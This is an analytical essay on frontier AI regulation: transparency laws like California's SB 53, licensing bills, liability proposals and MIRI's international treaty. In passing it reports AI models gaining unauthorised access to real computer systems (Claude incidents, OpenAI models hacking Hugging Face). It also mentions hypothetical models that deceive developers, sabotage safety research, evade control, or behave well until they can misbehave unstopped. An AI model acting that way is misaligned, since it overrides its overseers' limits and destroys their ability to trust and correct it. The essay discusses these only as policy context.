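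Anthropic's proposal would have required a covered company to write and follow a safety framework, which Anthropic called a "secure development framework", before deploying a model. The framework would have had to identify the models it applied to, describe how the company would assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and explain how the company could change the framework. It would also have had to name a responsible officer and describe how employees could raise concerns without retaliation. The company would have had to keep copies for at least five years.

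Anthropic defined catastrophic risks as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and significant harm from models acting autonomously against the intentions of their developers and users. The definition left out cyberattacks by people using models, although SB 1047 had covered them and Anthropic had emphasized them in its October 2024 post. Within a year the omission looked like a mistake, because cyberattacks were the first of these dangers that Anthropic said had arrived.

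The proposal would have required companies to publish the framework on their websites and certify that they were complying with it. With each new model or substantial new capability, they would also have had to publish a system card summarising the tests, results and safeguards. They could redact trade secrets, confidential business information and anything that would endanger the public or the model's security, if they identified and justified each omission.

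The framework would have banned intentionally false or materially misleading statements about compliance. An attorney general could have sought civil penalties for material violations, but companies would have had the right to 30 days to correct them. Anthropic also meant the ban to protect whistleblowers, because once lying about compliance was illegal, existing protections would apply to employees who reported it.

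The proposal did not include outside audits, a minimum standard of safety or any power to stop a model. A company that followed a weak plan and described it honestly would have fully complied. Anthropic also did not ask for the liability that it had wanted to make the centre of SB 1047, so victims of a catastrophe would have had to rely on existing law. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington advocacy group, was among the advocates who wanted more. In its 2026 principles for federal law, it called for independent assurance that developers meet standards and a defined procedure to restrict or pause deployment in the most serious cases.

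### Tests that go out of date

Anthropic's main argument against stricter rules was that methods of evaluating AI models become outdated within months. This was a more specific version of its 2024 warning about locking in poor practices.

In its October 2024 post, Anthropic reported that the best score on a test of real software engineering problems had risen from about 2% to 49% in a year. On a set of hard science questions, models' scores rose from 38.8% to 77.3% in ten months, close to the 81.2% scored by human experts. The Institute for Security and Technology reviewed a framework that OpenAI proposed in 2026 and found that its severe-risk evaluations, comparable transparency reports and third-party audits all relied on methods that still did not exist.

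That tests change quickly is a weak reason to have no standard, because a law can set a standard without naming a test, as SB 1047 would have done. Anthropic itself had suggested in October 2024 that regulators could apply "some standard of reasonableness" and leave the details to companies.

Disclosure is also less useful when the tests summarised in a system card are poor. Anthropic itself warned in its 2023 comment that a model is not necessarily safe just because red teamers fail to get dangerous information out of it. Publishing the result helps because other researchers can criticise the method, but they will usually know less about the test than the company that ran it.

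Anthropic replies that standards should start flexible and become firmer as experts reach a consensus. That sequence is reasonable, but the 2025 proposal contained no date or event that would trigger the next stage, so the interim rules could have lasted until legislators changed them.

### Plans that developers write and rewrite

Anthropic also argued that a disclosure law would make voluntary practices permanent. In 2025 nothing prevented developers from withdrawing their safety frameworks as their models became more powerful.

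California soon tested the idea. Two days after Anthropic's proposal came out, Senator Scott Wiener credited the new disclosure duties in SB 53 to a working group convened by Newsom, in a press release titled *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill that September, and since January 2026 large developers have had to publish safety frameworks and follow them.

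The first prominent allegation of a breach came within six weeks. Nolan (2026) reported for Fortune, in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and rated its cybersecurity risk as "high". OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards at that level to prevent a model from deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards.

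OpenAI replied that it needed these safeguards only if a model also had long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for extended periods. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. It admitted that its framework was ambiguously worded and that it relied on proxy tests because it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy. Nathan Calvin, by then at Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. The California Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

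Disclosure let an outside group compare OpenAI's published promise with what the company had done, and OpenAI had to explain itself in public. But the argument was about the meaning of a sentence OpenAI had written and about a property OpenAI could not reliably measure. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) had objected that the law offers no systematic way to verify compliance, and that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The Codex case fits that description well, although a watchdog raised the issue rather than a whistleblower.

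Whistleblowers may also be less help than the law's supporters hoped. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed whom SB 53 protects. The penalties are modest too. According to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), the maximum is $1 million per violation for companies with revenue above $500 million, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest of them.

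Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged breach especially embarrassing "given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". SB 53 lets a company choose its own plan and change it at any time, as long as the company follows the plan and doesn't lie about it. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) similarly criticized the law for having companies disclose what they intend to do, when catastrophic risk calls for verifying that they comply.

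Requiring developers to follow their own plans may even reward weak plans. Suppose one developer promises not to release a model until outside biologists have tried and failed to get its help with a dangerous virus, while another promises to consider appropriate safeguards. A court could recognise a breach of the first promise much more easily than a breach of the second, so a lawyer trying to reduce a developer's legal risk would recommend the second.

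Anthropic argues that publishing safety plans lets the public and policymakers tell responsible developers from irresponsible ones. This gives companies a reason to write good plans if customers, employees or legislators care enough to read them. It will do little about a company that is willing to look bad, which is why Anthropic's 2024 post also asked for incentives.

Companies can also rewrite their plans. In a post about its compliance with SB 53, Anthropic claimed that the law "ensures these commitments can't be abandoned quietly". The best available evidence suggests that quiet changes are common. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive public versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks, commitment by commitment. Of the changes that affected what a developer had to do, 64% could not be fully identified from the developer's own account of the revision. The figure was 30%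 under a more generous test that gave credit for mentioning the general type of commitment.

Three-quarters of the changes in Zhu's study weakened or removed a commitment. Developers failed to clearly announce 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings. The exact numbers call for some caution because Zhu used a Claude-based system for the first round of coding, no second person coded the changes independently, and a change that both strengthened and weakened a commitment counted as a weakening. The study also includes voluntary frameworks, so it does not measure how often anyone broke the law.

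SB 53 requires a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version within 30 days and justify the change, but not to list everything that changed. A company can therefore explain the main reason for a revision and leave readers to find the smaller changes by comparing two long documents. Zhu proposes requiring a complete list.

Anthropic does better than most companies in Zhu's study. It has published a marked-up comparison for every revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy since version 2.2, and the one Zhu checked showed all five material changes. But that policy is still voluntary. Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53, and Zhu found that the company had withdrawn the framework's first three versions from the website that hosts it. A changelog describes the revisions, but readers can't check it against the old texts. Anthropic's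 2025 proposal would not have prevented this, because it required companies to keep old versions but not to leave them public.

Anthropic says it has two documents because its voluntary policy should reflect best practice, even where this goes beyond the law. That is sensible, and it may encourage the company to promise more than it would if it could be penalized for breaking any promise. But a commitment found only in the voluntary policy is probably no more enforceable than it was before SB 53.

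### Who has to comply, and what changes for them

Limiting the rules to the largest developers was meant to protect startups whose models posed little risk. One objection is that revenue and computing power are crude measures of danger. Anthropic had raised this objection in 2023, when it warned that rules based mainly on computing power would probably cover too much or too little, and recommended judging models by their capabilities.

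California's SB 53 shows how narrow the coverage can be. Most of the law applies only to developers above both a revenue threshold of $500 million and a computing threshold of 10^26 operations (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Outside analysts estimated at the time that only a few models had passed the computing threshold, though other major laboratories would probably follow soon. Anthropic's proposal was broader on revenue, with a suggested cutoff of $100 million. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) proposed a computing threshold one-tenth of California's but raised its own revenue cutoff to $500 million.

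There is still a good case for starting with the largest companies, which train the most capable models and can easily afford to publish a plan. But the exemption relies on small developers not reaching dangerous capabilities cheaply, and legislators would have to keep lowering the thresholds as training became more efficient.

A more awkward objection is that the proposal asked Anthropic to do what it was already doing. Anthropic openly described the secure development framework as akin to its own Responsible Scaling Policy, and it was already publishing system cards. If the law simply copied these practices, Anthropic would gain a reputation for supporting regulation at very little cost, while its competitors would have to take on some of the costs it already bore. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of bills up to June 2026 by the think tank CSIS, found a similar pattern in state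 legislation, where the most demanding bills had failed and the ones that became law resembled existing industry practice.

Still, a rule that changes nothing for the most careful company may change a good deal for others. According to Zhu, Elon Musk's company xAI revised its safety framework four times without publishing an account of the changes. A law would also have made it harder for Anthropic to abandon its own practices under commercial pressure. When a rule doesn't burden the company proposing it, there is fair reason to examine that company's motives, but the lack of burden is a poor test of the rule itself. A better test is how much the other developers had to change.

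OpenAI, by comparison, lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, then in August 2026 asked California to go further, a month after its models hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) quoted an expert who thought the request might be partly intended to hinder competitors. Outsiders suspect self-interest whether a company opposes or supports a rule, and they are often right in both cases.

### Evidence for later rules

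Anthropic argued that published frameworks and test results would help policymakers decide whether further regulation was necessary. It did not claim that anyone had proved AI catastrophes likely. This argument is probably its best, because it can appeal both to people who expect a catastrophe and to people who don't.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, defends SB 53 on similar grounds. Governments risk acting too early or too late, and disclosure lets them learn in the meantime. But the report treats SB 53 as a first step, and recommends that California build up independent assessment and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

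Anthropic's 2025 framework left out some of the most useful evidence because it did not require developers to report safety incidents. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, but the framework would not have required it to do so. SB 53 does require developers to report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. Anthropic supported that law, so it evidently had no objection in principle.

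Anthropic's proposal also left a gap around models that a company uses only internally. Its duties applied when a company deployed a model, and it required a system card when the company deployed a new one, but it didn't require a separate report on internal use. A developer might use a powerful model for AI research for months before selling it. SB 53 goes further by requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. But in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) found little guidance on what developers should disclose about these models. They propose that developers report on capabilities, usage, safeguards and governance.

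Evidence also has to arrive in time. If developers disclose a dangerous capability only when they release a model, and legislators take two years to respond, people will be exposed to the danger for those two years. Anthropic has never expected the risks to grow slowly, which is when learning before legislating works best.

### Anthropic's change of position in June 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* said that the pace of progress meant "transparency alone is no longer sufficient". Anthropic now wanted compulsory independent evaluation and a government power to block or deter dangerous deployments. In October 2024 it had given governments eighteen months to act, and that period had ended in April 2026.

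Anthropic's main evidence was Claude Mythos Preview, one of its models, which had discovered thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic argued that such a model could help attackers as well as defenders, and that similar progress might make it easier to develop biological weapons. It also worried about systems that escape their developers' control, and about AI that automates AI research and so speeds up the other dangers.

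In his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei gave two reasons for having settled for transparency earlier. One was Anthropic's familiar argument that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew enough about the risks to write good detailed laws. The other was political. Most policymakers still saw AI as an ordinary technology, and measures such as transparency laws "felt like all that was possible". He now wrote that these measures were not enough.

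Both reasons can be true, but they affect the dispute with the advocates differently. If the risks were too unclear for good rules, the advocates who wanted binding standards in 2024 were premature. If the obstacle was political, they were asking for something Anthropic also thought necessary, and the disagreement was largely about tactics. Neither reason explains very well why Anthropic dropped the confidential register of training runs. Anthropic had recommended the register in 2023, when the risks were less clear than in 2025, and the government could have run it without knowing which precautions worked.

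## Licensing, liability and limits on development: what advocates proposed

By June 2026 Anthropic was asking for compulsory outside evaluation and a government power to block dangerous releases. Some safety advocates had already asked for much more, though their proposals differed. The Center for AI Policy drafted a licensing law. The law professor Gabriel Weil wanted to make developers pay for the risks they impose on others. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wanted an international ban on training the most powerful models. SB 1047 would have required neither licences nor a ban.

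Other advocates asked for less. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Frontier AI Framework* (2026) would require developers to report confidentially to the federal government every quarter on how far they had automated their own research, and to report material changes within four business days.

### Licensing

In April 2024 the Center for AI Policy, a Washington nonprofit, published a model bill that members of Congress could introduce or borrow from. Zvi Mowshowitz went through it section by section in *RTFB*. He agreed with most of its core ideas but had many complaints about how they would work.

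The bill would have created a federal agency to sort models into four tiers. At first, developers would have had no duties for models trained with fewer than 10^24 operations. Above that line, they would have had to register their training plans and test the model every month. A model that scored 80% on any of several listed benchmarks would have counted as "high-concern" and needed permits, and its developer would have had to stop training it. The bill also put models at or very near the frontier in this tier, on the grounds that nobody fully understood the threats they posed.

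A high-concern model would need separate permits for the hardware, the training run, possession of the finished weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and release to a particular set of users. Developers would have to apply again after substantially changing the model. Developers of narrow tools, such as weather forecasting systems, could fill in a form of less than two pages.

The agency would have scored each application instead of checking it against fixed requirements. For a training permit, it would have considered how capable the developer intended the model to be, why the developer thought this was safe, and whether the developer would halt training if the model developed in unexpected ways. For release, it would have looked for evidence that the model was "robustly aligned", meaning it reliably did what its developers intended. It would also have considered whether the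 developer could trace and shut down the model, and whether the model could help with biological weapons or hacking, or spread by itself. The applicant's resources and reputation would have counted too.

Three randomly chosen officials, whom the bill called AI judges, would have had 60 days to decide on an application, with help from private technical evaluators. They could approve it, attach conditions, ask for revisions or refuse. A company could appeal a refusal to a standing board and then to the courts. If the company trained the model despite a refusal, the people responsible could go to prison for 10 to 25 years. Someone who used or improved a frontier model without ever applying faced at most a year in prison. Mowshowitz disliked that gap because it made never applying safer than applying and being refused.

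A year later the Center for AI Policy (2025) published a narrower bill, which exempted developers who spent less than $1 billion on training. Before a model was released, independent auditors would have to confirm that it had adequate safeguards against catastrophe. A new Frontier AI Administration would review the audit and could demand more safeguards before issuing a permit. SB 1047's threshold was $100 million, so the 2025 bill would have covered fewer companies, but it would have imposed much stricter requirements on them.

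Jason Green-Lowe, executive director of the Center for AI Policy, said the centre was not trying to stop AI progress. Its *Model Legislation* (2025) says the bill was ambitious by the standards of Congress but roughly the minimum needed for a reasonable chance of survival. The centre also offered to help legislators who wanted to use only a small part of the bill.

Governments could also introduce licensing in stages. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that developers first notify the government of large training runs, later submit risk assessments before starting them, and perhaps eventually need approval, as they would for a rocket launch or a high-risk biological experiment. The first stage closely resembles the register that Anthropic recommended in 2023 and later dropped. Starting with notification would let a regulator learn what normal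 training runs look like before it had to refuse any.

### Liability

Under a licensing law, officials decide whether a model is safe enough, whereas liability leaves that decision to the developer but makes a bad one more expensive.

Most American accident law rests on negligence, so a victim has to prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil argues that this requirement is one of two shortcomings in current law. A developer might take every standard industry precaution and still release a model with a serious chance of causing a disaster, and a victim might find it very hard to prove that the developer was careless.

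Weil would instead apply strict liability, which makes defendants pay for the harm they cause even if they were careful. Courts already do this for "abnormally dangerous" activities. *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of rubble from a neighbour's dynamite and a bite from a neighbour's pet tiger. Weil thinks frontier AI development should be treated in much the same way.

This would remove one weakness of Anthropic's deterrence model, because a court would no longer need to determine what best practice was. It would still have to decide whether the model had caused the harm, which could be difficult if a terrorist had also used textbooks and a search engine.

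The other shortfall concerns punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation and which American law greatly limits. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters so large that nobody could pay compensation for them. He therefore wants courts to use punitive damages in smaller cases to charge developers for the larger disasters they risked.

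Suppose that releasing a model brings a one-in-a-million chance of a catastrophe costing $10 trillion. The expected harm is $10 million, but no court will ever make the developer pay for the catastrophe. Suppose there is also a 1% chance that the same kind of failure causes a smaller accident and the victims win a lawsuit. If the court adds punitive damages of $1 billion, the developer's expected payment is 1% of that, or $10 million, which gives it a financial reason to care about the catastrophe. In general, if *U* is the expected uninsurable harm and *q* is the chance of a successful suit over a smaller accident, the punitive damages should be *U*/*q*.

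The arithmetic is simple, but nobody knows whether the chance of catastrophe is one in a million or one in a hundred thousand. The higher probability would raise the award to $10 billion. Weil recognizes that courts would need help, and one post in his series on liability law and existential risk is about what technical safety researchers could do to make such damages workable.

Weil also wants compulsory insurance, because a company can't lose more than it has. Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026) summarises his framework as requiring developers to carry more cover as their models gain potentially dangerous capabilities. An insurer facing a possible $1 billion award would want to examine the model before covering it. If every insurer refused, the developer could not lawfully release the model, so compulsory insurance could work as a kind of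 private licensing.

Researchers who take AI risk seriously disagree about how much AI governance should rely on liability. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see it mainly as a way to fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability directly addresses the underlying problem, that developers do not bear the full cost of the risks they create. The Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill combined the two approaches by including both permits and strict liability, and it let the agency require insurance.

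### Limits on development

Some advocates reject the assumption behind both licensing and liability that a careful enough company could build the next model safely. David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal, told The Indian Express that "regulation is not enough" and called for an immediate, indefinite and international moratorium on frontier AI development.

Proposals of this kind have become much more detailed since *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) noted that few people had tried to draft such a treaty. MIRI's first attempt, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, warned, "We are not policy experts". Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) published a longer version that November in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Superintelligence here means AI that far surpasses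 people.

Under the agreement described in MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the United States and China would sign first and other countries would join later. No signatory could allow a training run of more than 10^24 operations. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took more than ten times that. The limit is a hundredth of SB 1047's threshold. At the same level, the Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill only began to require monthly tests. Runs above 10^22 operations would need approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors.

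MIRI would enforce the limit mainly through hardware, because software is easy to copy and hide. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC makes them, and TSMC depends on machines that only ASML sells. Inspectors could watch those few companies and track the chips they produce. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, would have to move their chips to a monitored facility. A well-funded university laboratory owns about that much computing power, so the agreement would affect many people who do not intend to build superintelligence.

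A fixed cap would become less effective as training methods improved. If researchers halved the computation needed for a given model every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^24 in less than seven years. MIRI therefore also wants to restrict research into more efficient training, faster chips and ways of spreading training across many sites. These restrictions are among the most intrusive parts of the agreement, but without them the cap would probably need to fall repeatedly. Narrow applications such as medical diagnosis would remain legal.

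Two national bills followed in September 2026. ControlAI, a British campaign group, wrote one of them. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* explains that it would ban the development of superintelligence in Britain, restrict its precursors and start work on a treaty. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it as a private member's bill, a type that very rarely becomes law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

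In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar turned Sanders's call for a pause and a permanent ban on superintelligence into a bill. The pause would last until a new cabinet-level department had written safety rules. A licensing system would then require companies to get a federal charter to build advanced AI and federal approval to release a model, as Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) reported. The safety researchers who endorsed the bill include Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe of OpenAI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), which described the bill as unlikely to pass Congress.

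The bill's definition of superintelligence may leave it unclear which systems are covered. In their summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar include any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor could argue that the best models already do this, although Casar promised that no one was coming to take away people's ChatGPT. The penalties include up to 20 years in prison. MIRI's numerical limit is cruder, but a company could tell whether it had crossed it.

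### A disputed biological test

Suppose a developer tests a new model and concludes that it is safe to release, but an outside evaluator runs its own tests and thinks the model would materially help someone make a biological weapon. The table shows what the developer would have to do under California's SB 53, ordinary negligence law, Weil's framework and the Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill.

| | Before release | After release | After harm |
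|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure (SB 53) | Publish a safety framework, follow it and publish a report on the model | Report critical safety incidents to the state | Face penalties if it broke its framework or lied |
| Negligence | Take reasonable care, which probably includes a serious response to the warning | Keep taking reasonable care | Compensate victims who can prove carelessness and causation |
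| Strict liability with insurance | Buy cover that reflects the model's dangerous capabilities | Keep the cover and meet the insurer's conditions | Compensate victims even if it was careful, and perhaps pay punitive damages |
| Licensing | Convince a panel that may have heard from the evaluator | Obey the permit's conditions and apply again after substantial changes | Face strict liability, and prosecution if it knowingly broke the conditions |

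Under SB 53 the developer could release the model, unless its own framework promised to wait for an outside evaluator's agreement. The developer could not lie about the risk, but nobody with authority would have to decide whether it or the evaluator was right. If a contract bound the evaluator to silence, the public might never hear about the disagreement. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) points out that the law also creates no new liability for the harm a model does.

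Negligence law gives the developer a strong reason to listen to an evaluator's warning, because a jury would later see it. But it also gives the developer a reason not to hire an evaluator. Strict liability is better in this respect because the developer would pay whether or not anyone had warned it, so it would gain nothing by staying ignorant. Neither kind of liability would do much if the police arrested a plotter before he had hurt anyone, since there would be no victim to bring a lawsuit.

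Only licensing would require someone to settle the disagreement before release. The panel might refuse release or limit it to a few vetted laboratories. Under the 2025 bill, the developer could not get a permit without an auditor's approval, though it might look for a more agreeable auditor. If the evaluator had misjudged the model, the panel could wrongly refuse release and needlessly keep a useful product from the public, who would find it hard to detect the mistake.

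The timing matters most if the developer plans to publish the weights, because an agency that later suspends the permit can't recall copies people have already downloaded. Mowshowitz concluded that a high-concern model with open weights would fail most of the 2024 bill's criteria for release, because its developer could not trace users, shut the model down or stop people from removing its safeguards. He thought any reasonable set of criteria would lead to the same result.

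According to Scripps News, the Sanders and Casar bill would ban models that can help design biological weapons. In this case, if the regulator believed the evaluator, the developer could not bargain over conditions. MIRI's proposed agreement would have barred the developer from training a frontier-scale model in the first place.

### Whether a regulator could do the job

Licensing depends on recognising dangerous models, which in many cases nobody can yet do reliably. Anthropic raised the same problem in 2024 when it objected to SB 1047's Frontier Model Division. The Institute for Security and Technology reviewed OpenAI's proposals in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) and concluded that policymakers would have to do much of the work of building the missing tests and institutions.

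The Center for AI Policy had tried to prepare for this. The agency it proposed in 2024 could have updated its criteria, hired faster than other agencies and paid many of its staff 150% of the normal federal rate. But anyone who had worked at a frontier laboratory in the previous three years would have been barred from senior posts. This rule would have reduced conflicts of interest, but it would also have excluded many of the people who knew how to do the job. Mowshowitz worried about the revolving door but thought the rule might be too harsh. The 2025 bill gave the first examination to private auditors, who would have had to recruit from the same small group of experts.

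If nobody can say whether a model is safe, that could be a reason to refuse it a permit or a reason not to require one. Mowshowitz wanted the agency above all to avoid approving a dangerous model by mistake, and he complained that the appeals gave companies several chances to win. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely will worry more about good models waiting for approval. Better-drafted rules can shorten the wait, but they won't settle a disagreement about how dangerous the models are.

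### Favouritism and protection for incumbents

Although Mowshowitz supports strong regulation, he objected that an agency that can refuse a licence can also punish a company the government dislikes. He thought that considering an applicant's reputation when granting permits could lead to denying one to Elon Musk or locking out newcomers. But he also saw why the drafters wanted discretion, since a determined company could get round any rigid set of rules.

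The bill's emergency powers raise the same worry on a larger scale. The bill would have let the President declare an AI emergency for up to a year, during which the government could suspend permits, seize weights or halt development generally. Green-Lowe, in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine*, replied to one critic that the powers would lapse after two months unless the President approved them. This limits what an agency could do alone, but it does not protect against a president who wants to abuse the powers.

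A better reply is that governments already act against AI companies without such a law. In a commentary on a 2026 federal bill, LawAI criticised the government for improvising a heavy-handed response to one company, using legally questionable powers and offering no due process. A statute with written criteria and appeals could restrain officials as well as empower them. Vaguer criteria would restrain them less, and those in the 2024 bill were not very precise.

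Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the whole scheme an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint", meaning that the government would censor speech in advance. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) disagrees, comparing AI licensing to the approval of aircraft, drugs and nuclear plants. It argues that the procedures would protect developers well enough even if the First Amendment covers language models' output.

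People outside the safety movement often complain that licensing protects the companies that are already ahead. Jack Dorsey, the former chief executive of Twitter, supports independent evaluation but wrote that "Protecting a company’s commercial advantage is not a ‘safety goal’", as The Indian Express reported. A $1 billion threshold partly answers this complaint by sparing almost every startup. A well-funded newcomer about to compete with Anthropic or OpenAI would get less help from it, and would have no record of good behaviour to show the agency. Compulsory insurance might also favour the largest companies, which could probably get cover more easily.

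The complaint doesn't apply well to a cap on development. An incumbent would gain little from MIRI's proposed agreement, because the agreement would forbid the training runs that the incumbent's future products depend on.

### Slow courts and disasters nobody can insure

A lawsuit can last longer than several generations of AI models, so by the time a court ruled on one model, its developer might have replaced it with a much more capable one. The delay only partly weakens Weil's proposal, because a developer that expects to pay damages in five years already has a reason to be careful, and insurers would charge for the risk before release. But a company that expects to dominate the market within two years may not care enough about a judgment in five, and the delay is very bad for victims.

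The weakest part of the proposal is the link between small accidents and catastrophes. Weil acknowledges that companies might work hard to prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without making a catastrophe much less likely. They would then look safer and pay less in damages while the main danger remained. He would therefore allow punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest way of preventing the smaller harm would also have reduced the uninsurable risk. This rule would not cover catastrophes that have no smaller version, such as one caused by an AI system that behaved well until it was powerful enough to misbehave without being stopped.

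Weil reports that most objections to his proposals come from people who doubt the catastrophic risk or think the proposals are politically hopeless, rather than from people who accept the risk but dispute the proposals' merits.

### Foreign competition

President Trump and his allies argue that slowing American AI would help China. Some safety advocates had a similar worry about the Center for AI Policy's first bill. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post complained that the bill seemed to assume only America had serious computing power, and expected countries with looser laws to overtake the United States. American liability law has a similar gap, because victims may be unable to collect from a foreign developer with no assets in the country.

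Supporters of limits answer this in different ways. Sanders wants a treaty with China, while Steve Bannon, the former Trump strategist who joined him in calling for restrictions, wants to cut China off from American AI technology altogether, Texas Public Radio reported. These plans conflict, since China would have little reason to admit American inspectors while the United States was trying to block its access to the technology.

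MIRI argues that neither country benefits from a superintelligence it can't control, and that the two could check on each other without much trust. They would exchange information, open their facilities to short-notice inspections and keep using their own spies. If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, the others could impose sanctions or, as a last resort, attack the facility. MIRI argues that frightened governments might attack even without an agreement, and that the agreement would give them other options first.

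Verification remains difficult. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), Scher concedes that it is hard to tell benign AI work from dangerous work. In comments that Mowshowitz quoted, Jules Robins, a reader who strongly favored a law like the 2024 bill, cited a recent Google paper suggesting that developers might train a frontier model on computers in many places. If that became practical, Robins argued, monitoring large clusters of chips would miss some of the most important training runs. Mowshowitz expected such methods to stay inefficient for some time.

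Many people also object that no government has the political will to sign. MIRI replies that this is often true of a policy "right up until it suddenly isn't", and that a near miss or a surge of public concern could change minds quickly. It does not expect governments to adopt the whole agreement at once, and suggests starting with a joint American and Chinese promise not to use AI for attacks such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The two countries would then warn each other about major training runs, and only later negotiate limits on them.

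## State laws after SB 1047: California, New York and Illinois

The advocates and Anthropic both supported SB 53, the California bill that followed SB 1047, which Newsom signed in September 2025. They disagreed again over New York's RAISE Act until Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a weaker version close to SB 53. In 2026 the dispute shifted to outside audits. California's legislature had cut an audit requirement from SB 53, but Illinois now requires audits every year.

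### How SB 53 began

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom commissioned a report on how to regulate frontier models. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment, led the working group that wrote it. The group published the report in June 2025 and advocated a "trust but verify" approach. It argued that developers know the most about what their models can do and should have to share that knowledge, and it cited tobacco companies' concealment of what they knew about lung cancer. The group also favoured incident reports, whistleblower protection and third-party checks.

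Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 53. The Senate voted 37 to 0 for an early version, which covered whistleblowers and the CalCompute cluster. In July Wiener added disclosure requirements that followed the working group's report. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes the Secure AI Project's letter of support in its 16 July analysis, *SB 53* (2025).

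The letter says that the bill prescribes no technical standards and that its demands on large companies are minimal compared with what they already do voluntarily. Much of the letter is consistent with Anthropic's own views. SB 1047 would have let the state ask whether a developer's precautions were good enough, which was the main point of the 2024 dispute. The sponsors of SB 53 had dropped that demand before Anthropic took a public position on the new bill.

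The committee, chaired by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, wanted independent audits, and Wiener agreed to add them. The committee's staff had written that a teacher would not let students grade their own exams and expect complete honesty. From 2030, a large developer would have had to hire an auditor every year to check whether it had substantially followed its own safety protocol and whether the protocol was clear enough to tell. The auditor would then have sent the Attorney General a short summary. The committee chose the 2030 start because there were few qualified auditors, and it hoped the requirement would create a market for them.

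These audits would not have assessed the quality of a protocol, so a developer with a weak but clear one would have passed. Checking for clarity would still have been useful, because an auditor might have caught the ambiguity in OpenAI's framework before the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. However, the audits would not have started until 2030, too late for that dispute.

### What the law requires

SB 53 has two tiers. The lower tier covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. These developers must publish basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses and any restrictions on them. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority.

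Developers that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the developer decides that a model has become dangerous, how the developer then responds, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects unreleased model weights from theft. It must also cover risks from models the developer uses only internally.

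A catastrophic risk, under SB 53, is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
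- evade the control of its developer or user.

The July text also covered models that only assist in a cyberattack. The final definition seems to exclude an attack on a power grid in which a criminal directs the model through each step, because the criminal's direction would count as human oversight.

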